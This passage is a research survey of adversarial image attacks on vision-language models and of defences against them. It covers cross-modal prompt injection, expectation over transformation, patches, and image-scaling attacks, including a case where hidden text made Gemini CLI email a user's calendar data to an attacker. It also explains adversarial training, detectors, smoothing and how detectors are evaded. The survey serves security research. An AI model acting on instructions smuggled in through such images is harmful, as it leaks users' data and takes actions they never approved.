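Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, come closer to such an experiment. They wanted the model to answer a different question from the user's, such as "What is the animal in the picture?", as though the picture showed a sheep. They matched the numbers in the middle layers of the language model, where information from the picture and the question combines, rather than only encoder vectors. With a budget of 16/255, the attack worked an average of 66% of the time on public models that weren't used to calculate the image.

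That average assumes the attacker knows which surrogate works best for each target, and a real attacker might not. Success rates also varied widely between models. Images made on one version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded on BLIP-2 96% of the time in one set of pictures. On Qwen2.5-VL, the most modern model in the test, the rate was between 13% and 29% across three sets, even though the surrogate was its direct predecessor, Qwen2-VL.

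It is also unclear how often the attack changed which question the model answered. If the target answer is "a cat", a model that mistakes the picture for one of a cat may give that answer while still answering the original question. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that only matches the target picture's encoder vectors, and by their measure it succeeded 41% of the time. On Qwen2.5-VL with one set of pictures, it succeeded 56% of the time, against 29% for their own method. A good part of the 66% may therefore come from models misdescribing the picture. Matching the middle layers was also little better than matching other layers. In one comparison, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 89% for early layers and 87% for the last ones.

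An image can also affect a closed model in ways other than causing a wrong description. The images in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) make a model write at great length, which costs the company running it money. In a test with 50 pictures, images calculated on a public Qwen model made GPT-4o write 22.7% more words than an earlier attack did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% more. This is evidence that some influence on behaviour transfers. But writing more is a broad goal that many different responses would meet, and the effect is far smaller than the more than 200-fold increase that attackers have achieved using a model's own weights.

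A wrong description can still do harm without any instruction, as Wu and colleagues' false captions did when they misled shopping agents.

### Making damaged text readable

Pictures can contain words, so an attack on what a picture shows can also deliver an instruction. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), researchers at Cisco, compared the vector of each image of a printed instruction with the vector of the same words as plain text. They used public embedding models, which place text and pictures in one space. The further apart the two vectors were, the less often VLMs followed the instruction. Across twelve letter sizes, the correlation between this distance and how often the VLMs followed the instruction was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the VLM and the embedding model.

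When the letters were 20 pixels high, Mistral Large 3 followed 73.8% of 1,000 printed instructions, and GPT-4o followed 7.7%. At 6 pixels, the rates fell to 15.0% and 0.3%.

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) damaged images of black text on a white background by shrinking, rotating or blurring them. They then adjusted each image's pixels to make four public embedding models place it nearer to the original words. The limit on pixel changes was 32/255, twice that of the attacks on photographs. They chose 50 instructions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed as plain text but not as damaged images, so the success rate for both models was zero before the adjustment. GPT-4o judged the answers.

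| Damage to the text | GPT-4o after the changes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Letters 6 pixels high | 2% | 2% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 10% | 8% |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 16% | 22% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 8% | 14% |
| Heavy blur | 10% | 28% |

Each 2% is a single image. Because the researchers picked images that had failed once, a few might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. But luck is unlikely to explain the 28%, since Claude had followed only 0.7% of heavily blurred instructions in the larger set of 1,000.

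With the smallest letters, GPT-4o at first couldn't read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10. After the perturbation, it couldn't read 10, refused 28 and followed only one. The changes had made much of the text readable, but GPT-4o mostly refused the instructions. With heavy blur, Claude's empty answers fell from 39 to 14, and it followed more of the newly readable instructions. In other cases refusals fell too, which suggests that the changes affected more than legibility. The changes sometimes made the attack less effective. Mistral followed 86% of the instructions in text with blur, noise and low contrast before the changes and 74% after them.

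These closed models did follow the attacker's instructions, which the caption tests never showed. But the instruction was already written in the picture, and any model that could read it would understand it the same way. The perturbation only had to change how clearly an encoder represented something visible, which is the kind of effect that transfers, rather than make an unknown language model produce a chosen text.

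Cisco's blog post on the second study, *Reading Between the Pixels*, warns that such images could get past filters that extract text from pictures, but the paper lists the lack of tests against detection as a limitation. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* gives the example of a web page banner that tells an agent to send out a user's data. The study tested whether models followed instructions on plain white images, which are much easier for an attacker than a crowded web page.

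## Does the image still work after resizing, compression or printing?

A website may resize and compress an uploaded picture, and the software around a VLM often resizes it again. If the picture is on paper, it has also been printed and photographed before it reaches the model. Each of these steps changes pixel values, sometimes by more than the perturbation did.

### How ordinary processing erases a perturbation

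Rounding pixel values to whole numbers is the mildest of these steps, but it still undid some of Carlini and Wagner's smallest perturbations. Resizing does more because it combines neighbouring pixels. When it averages them, it removes fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. Suppose the four pixels in a two-by-two block all have the value 120, and the attacker changes them to 128, 112, 112 and 128. If software halves the picture's width and height by averaging, the block becomes a single pixel with the value 120, which erases the change. If the attacker had raised all four to 128, the average would be 128 and the change would survive.

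JPEG compression also mainly removes fine patterns. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. For example, the strength of a fine pattern might be rounded to the nearest multiple of 40. If a perturbation adds that pattern at strength 12 to a block that had none, rounding sets the strength back to 0. People hardly notice the loss of fine patterns, but a faint perturbation may consist largely of them.

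Cropping moves the remaining pixels without changing their values. An encoder that divides the picture into a fixed grid of squares 14 pixels across will see every adversarial change in a different position relative to that grid if five columns are removed from the left edge. This helps explain why the adversarial patches in *AgentHijack* stopped working when they moved. A camera also moves the pixels, while changing the image's angle, size, brightness and colours and adding noise.

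### Printed and photographed pictures

In 2016 nobody knew whether adversarial images would still work after being photographed. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered and unaltered images on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, used software to crop and straighten the photos, and ran Inception v3 to label them. They had calculated the perturbations without allowing for the printer or the camera.

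The table shows how many pictures Inception v3 still got wrong in the photograph, out of those it had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last column includes only pictures where the classifier had been at least 80% confident.

| Attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 16/255, confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient-sign step | 39% | 88% | 95% |
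| Repeated small steps | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 18% | 28% | 13% |

Repeated steps towards the least likely label made the most effective attack on the original files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. With each pixel value allowed to change by up to 16 out of 255, this attack cut Inception v3's accuracy to 1% on the files, and a single-step attack cut it to 36%. On the photographs, accuracy was 60% under the repeated-step attack and still 36% under the single-step one. Repeated steps find subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The repeated-step attacks survived less often when only the pictures that had fooled the classifier most confidently were used, probably because the high confidence depended on changes fitted to the exact pixel values.

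These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it was. Printing and photographing alone caused Inception v3 to mislabel between 20% and 29% of the unaltered pictures in the tests at the same budget. A picture also counted as still adversarial if it got any wrong label, even when the attack had aimed for a particular one. Each test used only 102 pictures, so small differences mean little.

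Kurakin and colleagues then used software to apply one kind of processing at a time to 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the images made with a single step or ordinary repeated steps. This makes sense because brightening a whole picture barely changes the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored the correct label for up to 80% or 90% of the images made with repeated steps.

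### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who expects the picture to be processed can include the processing in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to do this, called expectation over transformation. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size, so that the model receives t(x′) instead of the altered picture x′. The attacker chooses a range of transformations and minimises the average loss over all of them, estimated from a random sample:

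E[L(t(x′))] ≈ [L(t₁(x′)) + L(t₂(x′)) + … + L(t_N(x′))] / N

Here L is the loss for the target label, E is the average, and t₁ to t_N are the transformations drawn for the current step. The attacker runs the model on each transformed copy, computes the gradient through the transformation with respect to the original pixel values, averages these gradients, and draws new transformations for the next step. The attacks that averaged over many questions or many screenshots used the same idea.

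To keep the change small, Athalye and colleagues added a second term to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the average distance between the transformed adversarial image t(x′) and the transformed original t(x). They measured this distance in a colour space where equal distances look like roughly equal colour differences to people.

An image that has to survive many transformations usually needs a larger perturbation. Suppose raising one pixel value by a single step lowers the loss by 3 when the picture is upright but raises it by 2 when the picture is slightly rotated. The average loss over the two views falls by only 0.5, so the pixel value has to change by six steps to lower the average by 3. Many fine changes partly cancel like this because a small shift is enough to reverse their effect. The attacker has to rely on changes that help in most views, which tend to be coarser and easier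 to see. Athalye and colleagues found that an image needed a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and resizing together. No image can survive processing that replaces every pixel value with a random one.

The method was tested on 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label. The transformations combined rotations of up to 22.5 degrees with shifts, noise and changes in size and brightness. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label for 96.4% of the transformed copies.

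The method also works for solid objects. A computer draws each pixel as a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the attacker can trace the gradient from the image back to the surface and adjust those colours. In simulations with 200 pairs of object and target label, the model gave the target label to an average of 83.4% of views. The average change per pixel was about 100 times as large as for the flat pictures.

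The researchers then had two objects printed in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". They included lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors among the transformations, and took 100 photographs of each object from different sides.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
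| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2016 photographs, because the attacker chose the label and the camera moved around the object. But the attack was white-box, on a classifier that is now old, and some of the method's perturbations were noticeable, though people could still tell what the object was.

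### Patches that people can see

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They completely replaced one region of the picture, with no limit on its colours, instead of changing every pixel slightly. They used a variant of expectation over transformation that averages over different photographs as well as the patch's position, size and rotation. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene.

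In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster of the same size worked much less well. They suggest that a classifier that must give one label learns to detect the most prominent object, and that the sticker is more prominent to it than any real object. They expected a model that labels every object separately to report both a toaster and the banana.

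An attacker often doesn't need the patch to be invisible, because many systems process pictures that nobody checks, and a person who does notice the sticker may take it for decoration. The researchers also disguised patches as a tie-dyed peace sign, and these kept much of their effect. Size is a more serious limitation. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app that the researchers hadn't used to calculate it, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Bailey and colleagues' square for LLaVA also had to be much larger once its position varied.

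Patches for VLMs are also fragile unless the attacker designs them to be robust. NVIDIA optimised a white square for PaliGemma 2 without applying any transformations, and says the result depends so much on exact placement, lighting and camera noise that it would probably fail as a real sticker. The company recommends expectation over transformation for making robust test patches.

### Compression and newer models

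Compression still makes adversarial images less effective against recent vision-language models (VLMs). *PDA* (2026) reports that JPEG compression raised accuracy on adversarial images from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D, a test of object recognition, and from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. The model still got many answers wrong after compression, though it would have got some of them wrong without an attack.

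Larger changes can survive far more compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacked two models that control robots from camera pictures and written instructions, without holding the changes to a small pixel budget. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a photograph, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on OpenVLA and 100% on π₀-FAST. Without an attack, the same measure was 23% and 14%. The two papers used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but the results fit the pattern from the early classifiers.

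### When the resizing reveals the attack

An image-scaling attack relies on resizing. People see a harmless picture at full size, but an image service's software shrinks it into a different picture before the model receives it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated this on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains why an attacker can control the resized picture. Many resizing algorithms give some pixels much more weight than others, and may not use some at all. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm shrinks a row of nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six have no effect. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour, copies pixels from a regular grid. If it shrinks a picture to a quarter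 of its width and height, it uses one pixel in 16, so an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the entire smaller picture. At full size, the changed pixels are scattered among unchanged ones and can be hard to notice.

The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ that satisfies

scale(x + δ) ≈ z

where x is the picture people see and z is the one the model should receive. No model appears in this formula, so the attacker needs neither weights nor gradients, only the resizing algorithm and the size of its output. Common software offers few algorithms, and sending a service some test pictures can show which one it uses. Training a model to resist perturbations doesn't help either, as Quiring and colleagues point out, because after the resizing it receives an ordinary, clear picture of whatever the attacker chose.

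With a VLM, the picture produced by resizing can contain written instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on commercial products. In the main example, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which was connected to the user's calendar through the automation service Zapier. Text that appeared in the smaller picture made the assistant email calendar data to the attacker. The attack depended on the connection's default settings, which approved every action without asking the user. The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size picture rather than the one the model received. Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

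Measurements of how often such attacks succeed are still poor. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) searched for effective changes by adjusting each picture according to the model's answers. They report success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of this search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they used only 20 pictures and one model, and their abstract gives a different figure, 84.5%.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, ran a larger test of a related method. They used an image generator to blend the shapes of letters into detailed textures such as foliage or woven cloth, where the words become easier to read as the picture shrinks. An attack succeeded if a model didn't report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did after shrinking. The average over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash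 depended heavily on the final size:

| Final size in pixels | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6% |

The researchers chose 64 pixels as a stress test, and real services aren't known to use that size. When they put the pictures on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 68% of cases but acted on it in only 4%, against 2.3% for the baseline. Trail of Bits' attacks don't have the same size limit, because they set individual pixels to suit one resizing algorithm instead of relying on letters that appear as the image blurs.

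Quiring and colleagues rebuild the pixels that the scaling algorithm relies on before shrinking the picture, so the attacker loses control of the result. They claim that this stops every variant of the attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that the method can reduce image quality, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes ways around it that combine scaling with ordinary adversarial perturbations. Detection may be more dependable when the attacker replaces the whole picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports methods that detect such attacks reliably even when the attacker adapts to them.

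Blur and JPEG compression left the attack's success rate almost unchanged for Zhao and colleagues' pictures, because the letters in them are coarse enough to survive both. Pictures like these need a different check. Comparing the text a model finds in the same picture at several sizes lowered the success rate from 61% to 24%, with no false alarms on 70 harmless pictures.

Trail of Bits recommends avoiding the problem by limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service has to shrink pictures, the company says it should show users exactly what the model receives. It considers it even more important to require the user's confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action, such as sending an email.

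## Which defences work, and how well?

Adversarial training is the most widely tested defence against adversarial images, and it has held up better than most. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct label for each altered picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

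The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for a picture x with the correct label y, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. E is the average of this worst-case loss over the training pictures. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing weights θ that make this average as small as possible.

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower a linear model's score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two sets of weights both label a picture correctly. The first gives a score 0.5 above the dividing line, and its absolute values add up to 8. The second gives a score 0.3 above the line, and its absolute values add up to 2. Ordinary training favours the first set because its score is higher. Under attack, the first score falls by 0.8 and ends below the line, while the second falls by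 0.2 and stays above it. Adversarial training therefore favours the second set.

For a deep network, nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with PGD. They perturb each batch of pictures to raise the loss under the current weights, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed pictures. They compute new perturbations each time because the old ones no longer fit the new weights. If the true worst-case loss for a picture were small, no perturbation within the budget could change its label, but PGD may miss the worst case, so adversarial training gives evidence of resistance but no proof.

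The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images made by a single-step attack with a large budget, it learned to handle those images but showed no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify through ordinary training.

### The record on CIFAR-10

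RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack and improved versions of PGD. RobustBench's main ranking uses CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
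| Leading entry from October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Earlier record from 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Leading entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by almost 22 percentage points after Mądry and colleagues' network, up to October 2020, but by less than 8 points after that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 classifier first. Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference. They ran AutoAttack themselves and their classifier isn't in the ranking, so their result has had less outside checking.

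An accuracy of 73.71% is a large improvement on zero, but it is still poor security. The figure is an average over test pictures that the attacker didn't choose. An attacker who can try ten unrelated pictures has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the classifier gets wrong. The figure is also only an upper limit, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out, because a stronger attack may exist.

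Harder tasks give lower scores. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack in RobustBench's ranking is 42.66%.

The current leading defence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimate that using a ten-step attack in training makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They trained their classifier on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

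They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and used the results to predict how much more compute would improve robustness. They predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, and that reaching the human level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their best classifier needed. An extrapolation this large could easily be wrong, but it suggests that larger training runs alone won't solve the problem soon.

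In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also label about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. Roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted their original labels, because attacks on a robust network tend to change features that people use too. To get a perfect score at 8/255, a model would therefore have to give some pictures labels that people reject.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

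Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the accuracy of RobustBench's classifiers on unaltered pictures with that of ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the budget was only 4/255.

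These gaps are approximate. For 55 of the 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers in this comparison, Bunzel had no published score for an ordinary network of the same design, so used the score of a network with a related design. The average gap for the other 41 was similar, at 7.9 points.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many pictures an attacker alters. Let q be that share, and suppose an ordinary classifier gets every altered picture wrong. With Mądry and colleagues' figures, the robust network is more accurate overall when

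0.873(1 − q) + 0.458q > 0.952(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 15%. The 2024 leader has a much lower threshold. It is about 1.5% against the ordinary classifier in RobustBench's ranking, and 7% against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.5%. Most services probably receive far fewer adversarial images than that. Adversarial training makes sense for them mainly if one successful attack does much more harm than one ordinary mistake.

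### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Adversarial training of a whole VLM is expensive, so several groups have trained only the image encoder this way. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, started from the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA. They wanted a replacement that would fit into the existing model without any retraining of the language model or the projection. For an encoder φ and the original encoder φ₀, their loss for a picture x is

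max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where z is within the budget around x

The new encoder has to give every altered version of a picture nearly the same vector that the old encoder gave the original. The training requires no labels and keeps the vectors close to those the language model already handles. It took only about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues call the method FARE and compare it with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to match pictures with the names of ImageNet's classes.

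The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4/255. CIDEr, the caption score, measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100. The attacks were designed to make the answers as wrong as possible.

| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
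| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA still answered more than two-thirds of the questions wrongly under attacks meant only to cause errors. It did much better against attacks meant to make it output a particular sentence. In one example, an altered street scene made the original model output a web link, while the model with the FARE encoder described a busy street. Schlarmann and colleagues report that the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted these targeted attacks, but those trained at 2/255 didn't.

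Their claim that such hidden attacks on users are "no longer possible" is too strong, because the tests covered only faint changes of up to 4/255. Many of the attacks on agents and closed models used 16/255 or more, and an attacker who controls a patch may be able to change its pixels by any amount.

Keeping the new vectors close to CLIP's also limits how robust the encoder can become. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped that requirement. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on very large sets of captioned images, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% compared with replacement encoders such as FARE.

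The captions seem to matter as well as the amount of data. Before building whole VLMs, Malik and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could map each encoder's vectors onto CLIP's. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone kept much less of CLIP's ability to recognise new categories, and less of their own robustness, than those trained on pictures with captions.

Adversarial training can also include the language model. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it twice, first to train the encoder and again when teaching the VLM to follow instructions about pictures. Malik and colleagues found that the second stage depends on the first. Adversarially training a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder made it worse on both unaltered and attacked pictures. With a robust encoder, the same training added 1.9 points to the caption scores and 4.3% to accuracy on questions. These results come from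 a 7-billion-parameter research model, so they don't show what benefits or drawbacks the method would have in a leading commercial VLM.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked successful when their inventors tested them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, but images that fooled the models still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues did not have this flaw.

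Rounding can make a gradient disappear. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model receives it. A value of 115 becomes 128, and so do 114 and 116, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if the attacker lowers the value by 4, to 111, it rounds to 96. The defence has turned a change of 4 into a change of 32, making the attack stronger for this pixel.

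An attacker can get around a defence that rounds pixel values by including the rounding when running the model forwards and ignoring it when calculating the gradient backwards. The gradient is then slightly wrong, but it usually points in a useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method against defences with rounding or similar steps. Against defences that change the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes, as in expectation over transformation.

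A tester can often notice hidden gradients without knowing their cause. Mądry and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can be 70% accurate on such pictures, so the paper's attack must have been too weak.

A defence is also suspect when an attack that uses no gradients does better than PGD, as happened with Mądry and colleagues' own digit network under an L2 budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, flagged 11 of 12 set-ups that its developers knew to have hidden gradients. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

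### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive test, the tester knows exactly how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. It is reasonable to assume attackers have this knowledge because developers publish many defences, and attackers can learn how others work by experiment. A standard set of attacks is useful for comparing similar models, but it can miss a weakness that a new defence introduces.

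MeanSparse is an addition to trained classifiers that removes small variations in a network's internal numbers. Adding it to the 2024 RobustBench leader raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a new record. But when a test replaced the added operation with a smoother one to calculate slopes, accuracy fell to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original model. RobustBench now ranks MeanSparse second, while *VanillaBench* still reports 75.28% and describes it as the most robust model.

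Other corrections were larger. The measured accuracy under attack of a classifier with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack included images made by attacking a related classifier. RobustBench invites researchers to submit better attacks, so corrected figures may fall again.

Blurring and recompression need the same kind of test. The experiments with JPEG compression showed that they can restore many correct answers when the attacker hasn't prepared for them. Malik and colleagues found that strong random changes to a picture raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance on attacked pictures from almost nothing to about the level of their robust models, with little loss on unaltered pictures. In that test, the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the random changes.

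An attacker who knows about the random changes can use expectation over transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this general approach to defeat defences based on cropping, compression and random resizing. Random changes may still be worth using, because they take little compute and disrupt adversarial images made by attackers who didn't expect them. But the result against an uninformed attacker shouldn't be presented as the model's robustness.

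### Detectors

A service could leave its model unchanged and use a detector to try to reject adversarial images. The detector looks for statistical differences between altered and ordinary images, either in the pixels or in the model's internal numbers. This seems easier than labelling every altered image correctly, because the detector only has to notice that an image has been altered.

The difficulty is that the detector is usually another network, and an attacker can calculate gradients through it too. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score for the altered picture, the attacker minimises

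L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

The first term makes the model give the output the attacker wants, and the second makes the picture look ordinary to the detector. The constant λ sets their relative weight. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed new losses that defeated all ten detection methods they examined.

Researchers continue to propose detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that uses small auxiliary networks to reconstruct a classifier's earlier layers from its last layer. A poor reconstruction suggests that the layers are inconsistent, which the method treats as a sign of an attack. One version, for a classifier that compares patches of the picture, needs 80 auxiliary networks, which together have about a third as many parameters as the classifier.

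On CIFAR-10, this detector had a higher AUC than an older one, LID, against the single-step method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. LID's AUC ranged from 68% to 93% across the three attacks. On CIFAR-100, LID still did better against the single-step method.

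Those three attacks are designed to fool only the classifier, so the scores don't measure how well the detector works against an attacker who also tries to fool it. The comparison with LID offers little reassurance either, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated LID in 2018.

Even a detector that worked would raise false alarms. If a service receives a million pictures a day, ten of them adversarial, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 pictures, and even if it caught all ten attacks, only about one flagged picture in 1,000 would be an attack. The service would have to reject many harmless pictures or pay people to check them, and those people might see nothing wrong with the ten adversarial ones.

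### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Randomised smoothing guarantees protection against every attack that changes a picture by less than a certain amount, including attacks not yet invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the usual form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, classifies them all and outputs the most common label.

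Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability of the most common label among noisy copies, and pB the probability of the next most common. No perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the output, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.9 gives 1.28, and 0.1 gives −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

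R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The guarantee relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of the altered one. When the perturbation is small compared with the noise, most of these copies are about as likely to come from either image, so the shares of the labels can't change much. In the worst case, a perturbation of size d lowers the leading label's position on the bell curve by d/σ and raises the second label's by the same amount. In the example, a perturbation of 0.25 could at worst change the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 78% and 22%. The guarantee ends at 0.64, where both probabilities could reach 50%.

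This distance is very short compared with ordinary perturbation budgets. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2, which is 19 times an R of 0.64. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture, that R covers a change of less than 0.5/255 per value.

More noise would extend the guarantee but hide more of the picture. The software also has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per picture. Even if all 100,000 had the same label, R would be only about 1.9 at σ = 0.5, with 99.9% confidence in the estimate of pA. Reaching 12.2 would take a σ of about 3.2, over three times the whole range from black to white, which would leave nothing recognisable in the picture.

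The method gives useful results within its range. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against any perturbation with an L2 size below 0.5. However, the method requires many model runs, and the noise lowers accuracy. The guarantee is also only that the label won't change, so it can apply to pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

Other methods prove robustness directly for an L∞ budget. RobustBench includes a five-layer network that provably labels 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under any change within 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the current leader's accuracy.

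Neither kind of guarantee extends easily to a VLM that writes free text. Smoothing counts the labels a model gives to noisy copies of an image, so it needs a fixed set of labels. It could cover a yes-or-no question about a picture, but the model would give many differently worded answers to an open question.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

No available defence makes a model reliably robust, so developers can also design the surrounding software on the assumption that someone will fool the model. NVIDIA recommends checking inputs and outputs, adding guardrails around the model and using separate safety controls, but gives no measurements of how well these work.

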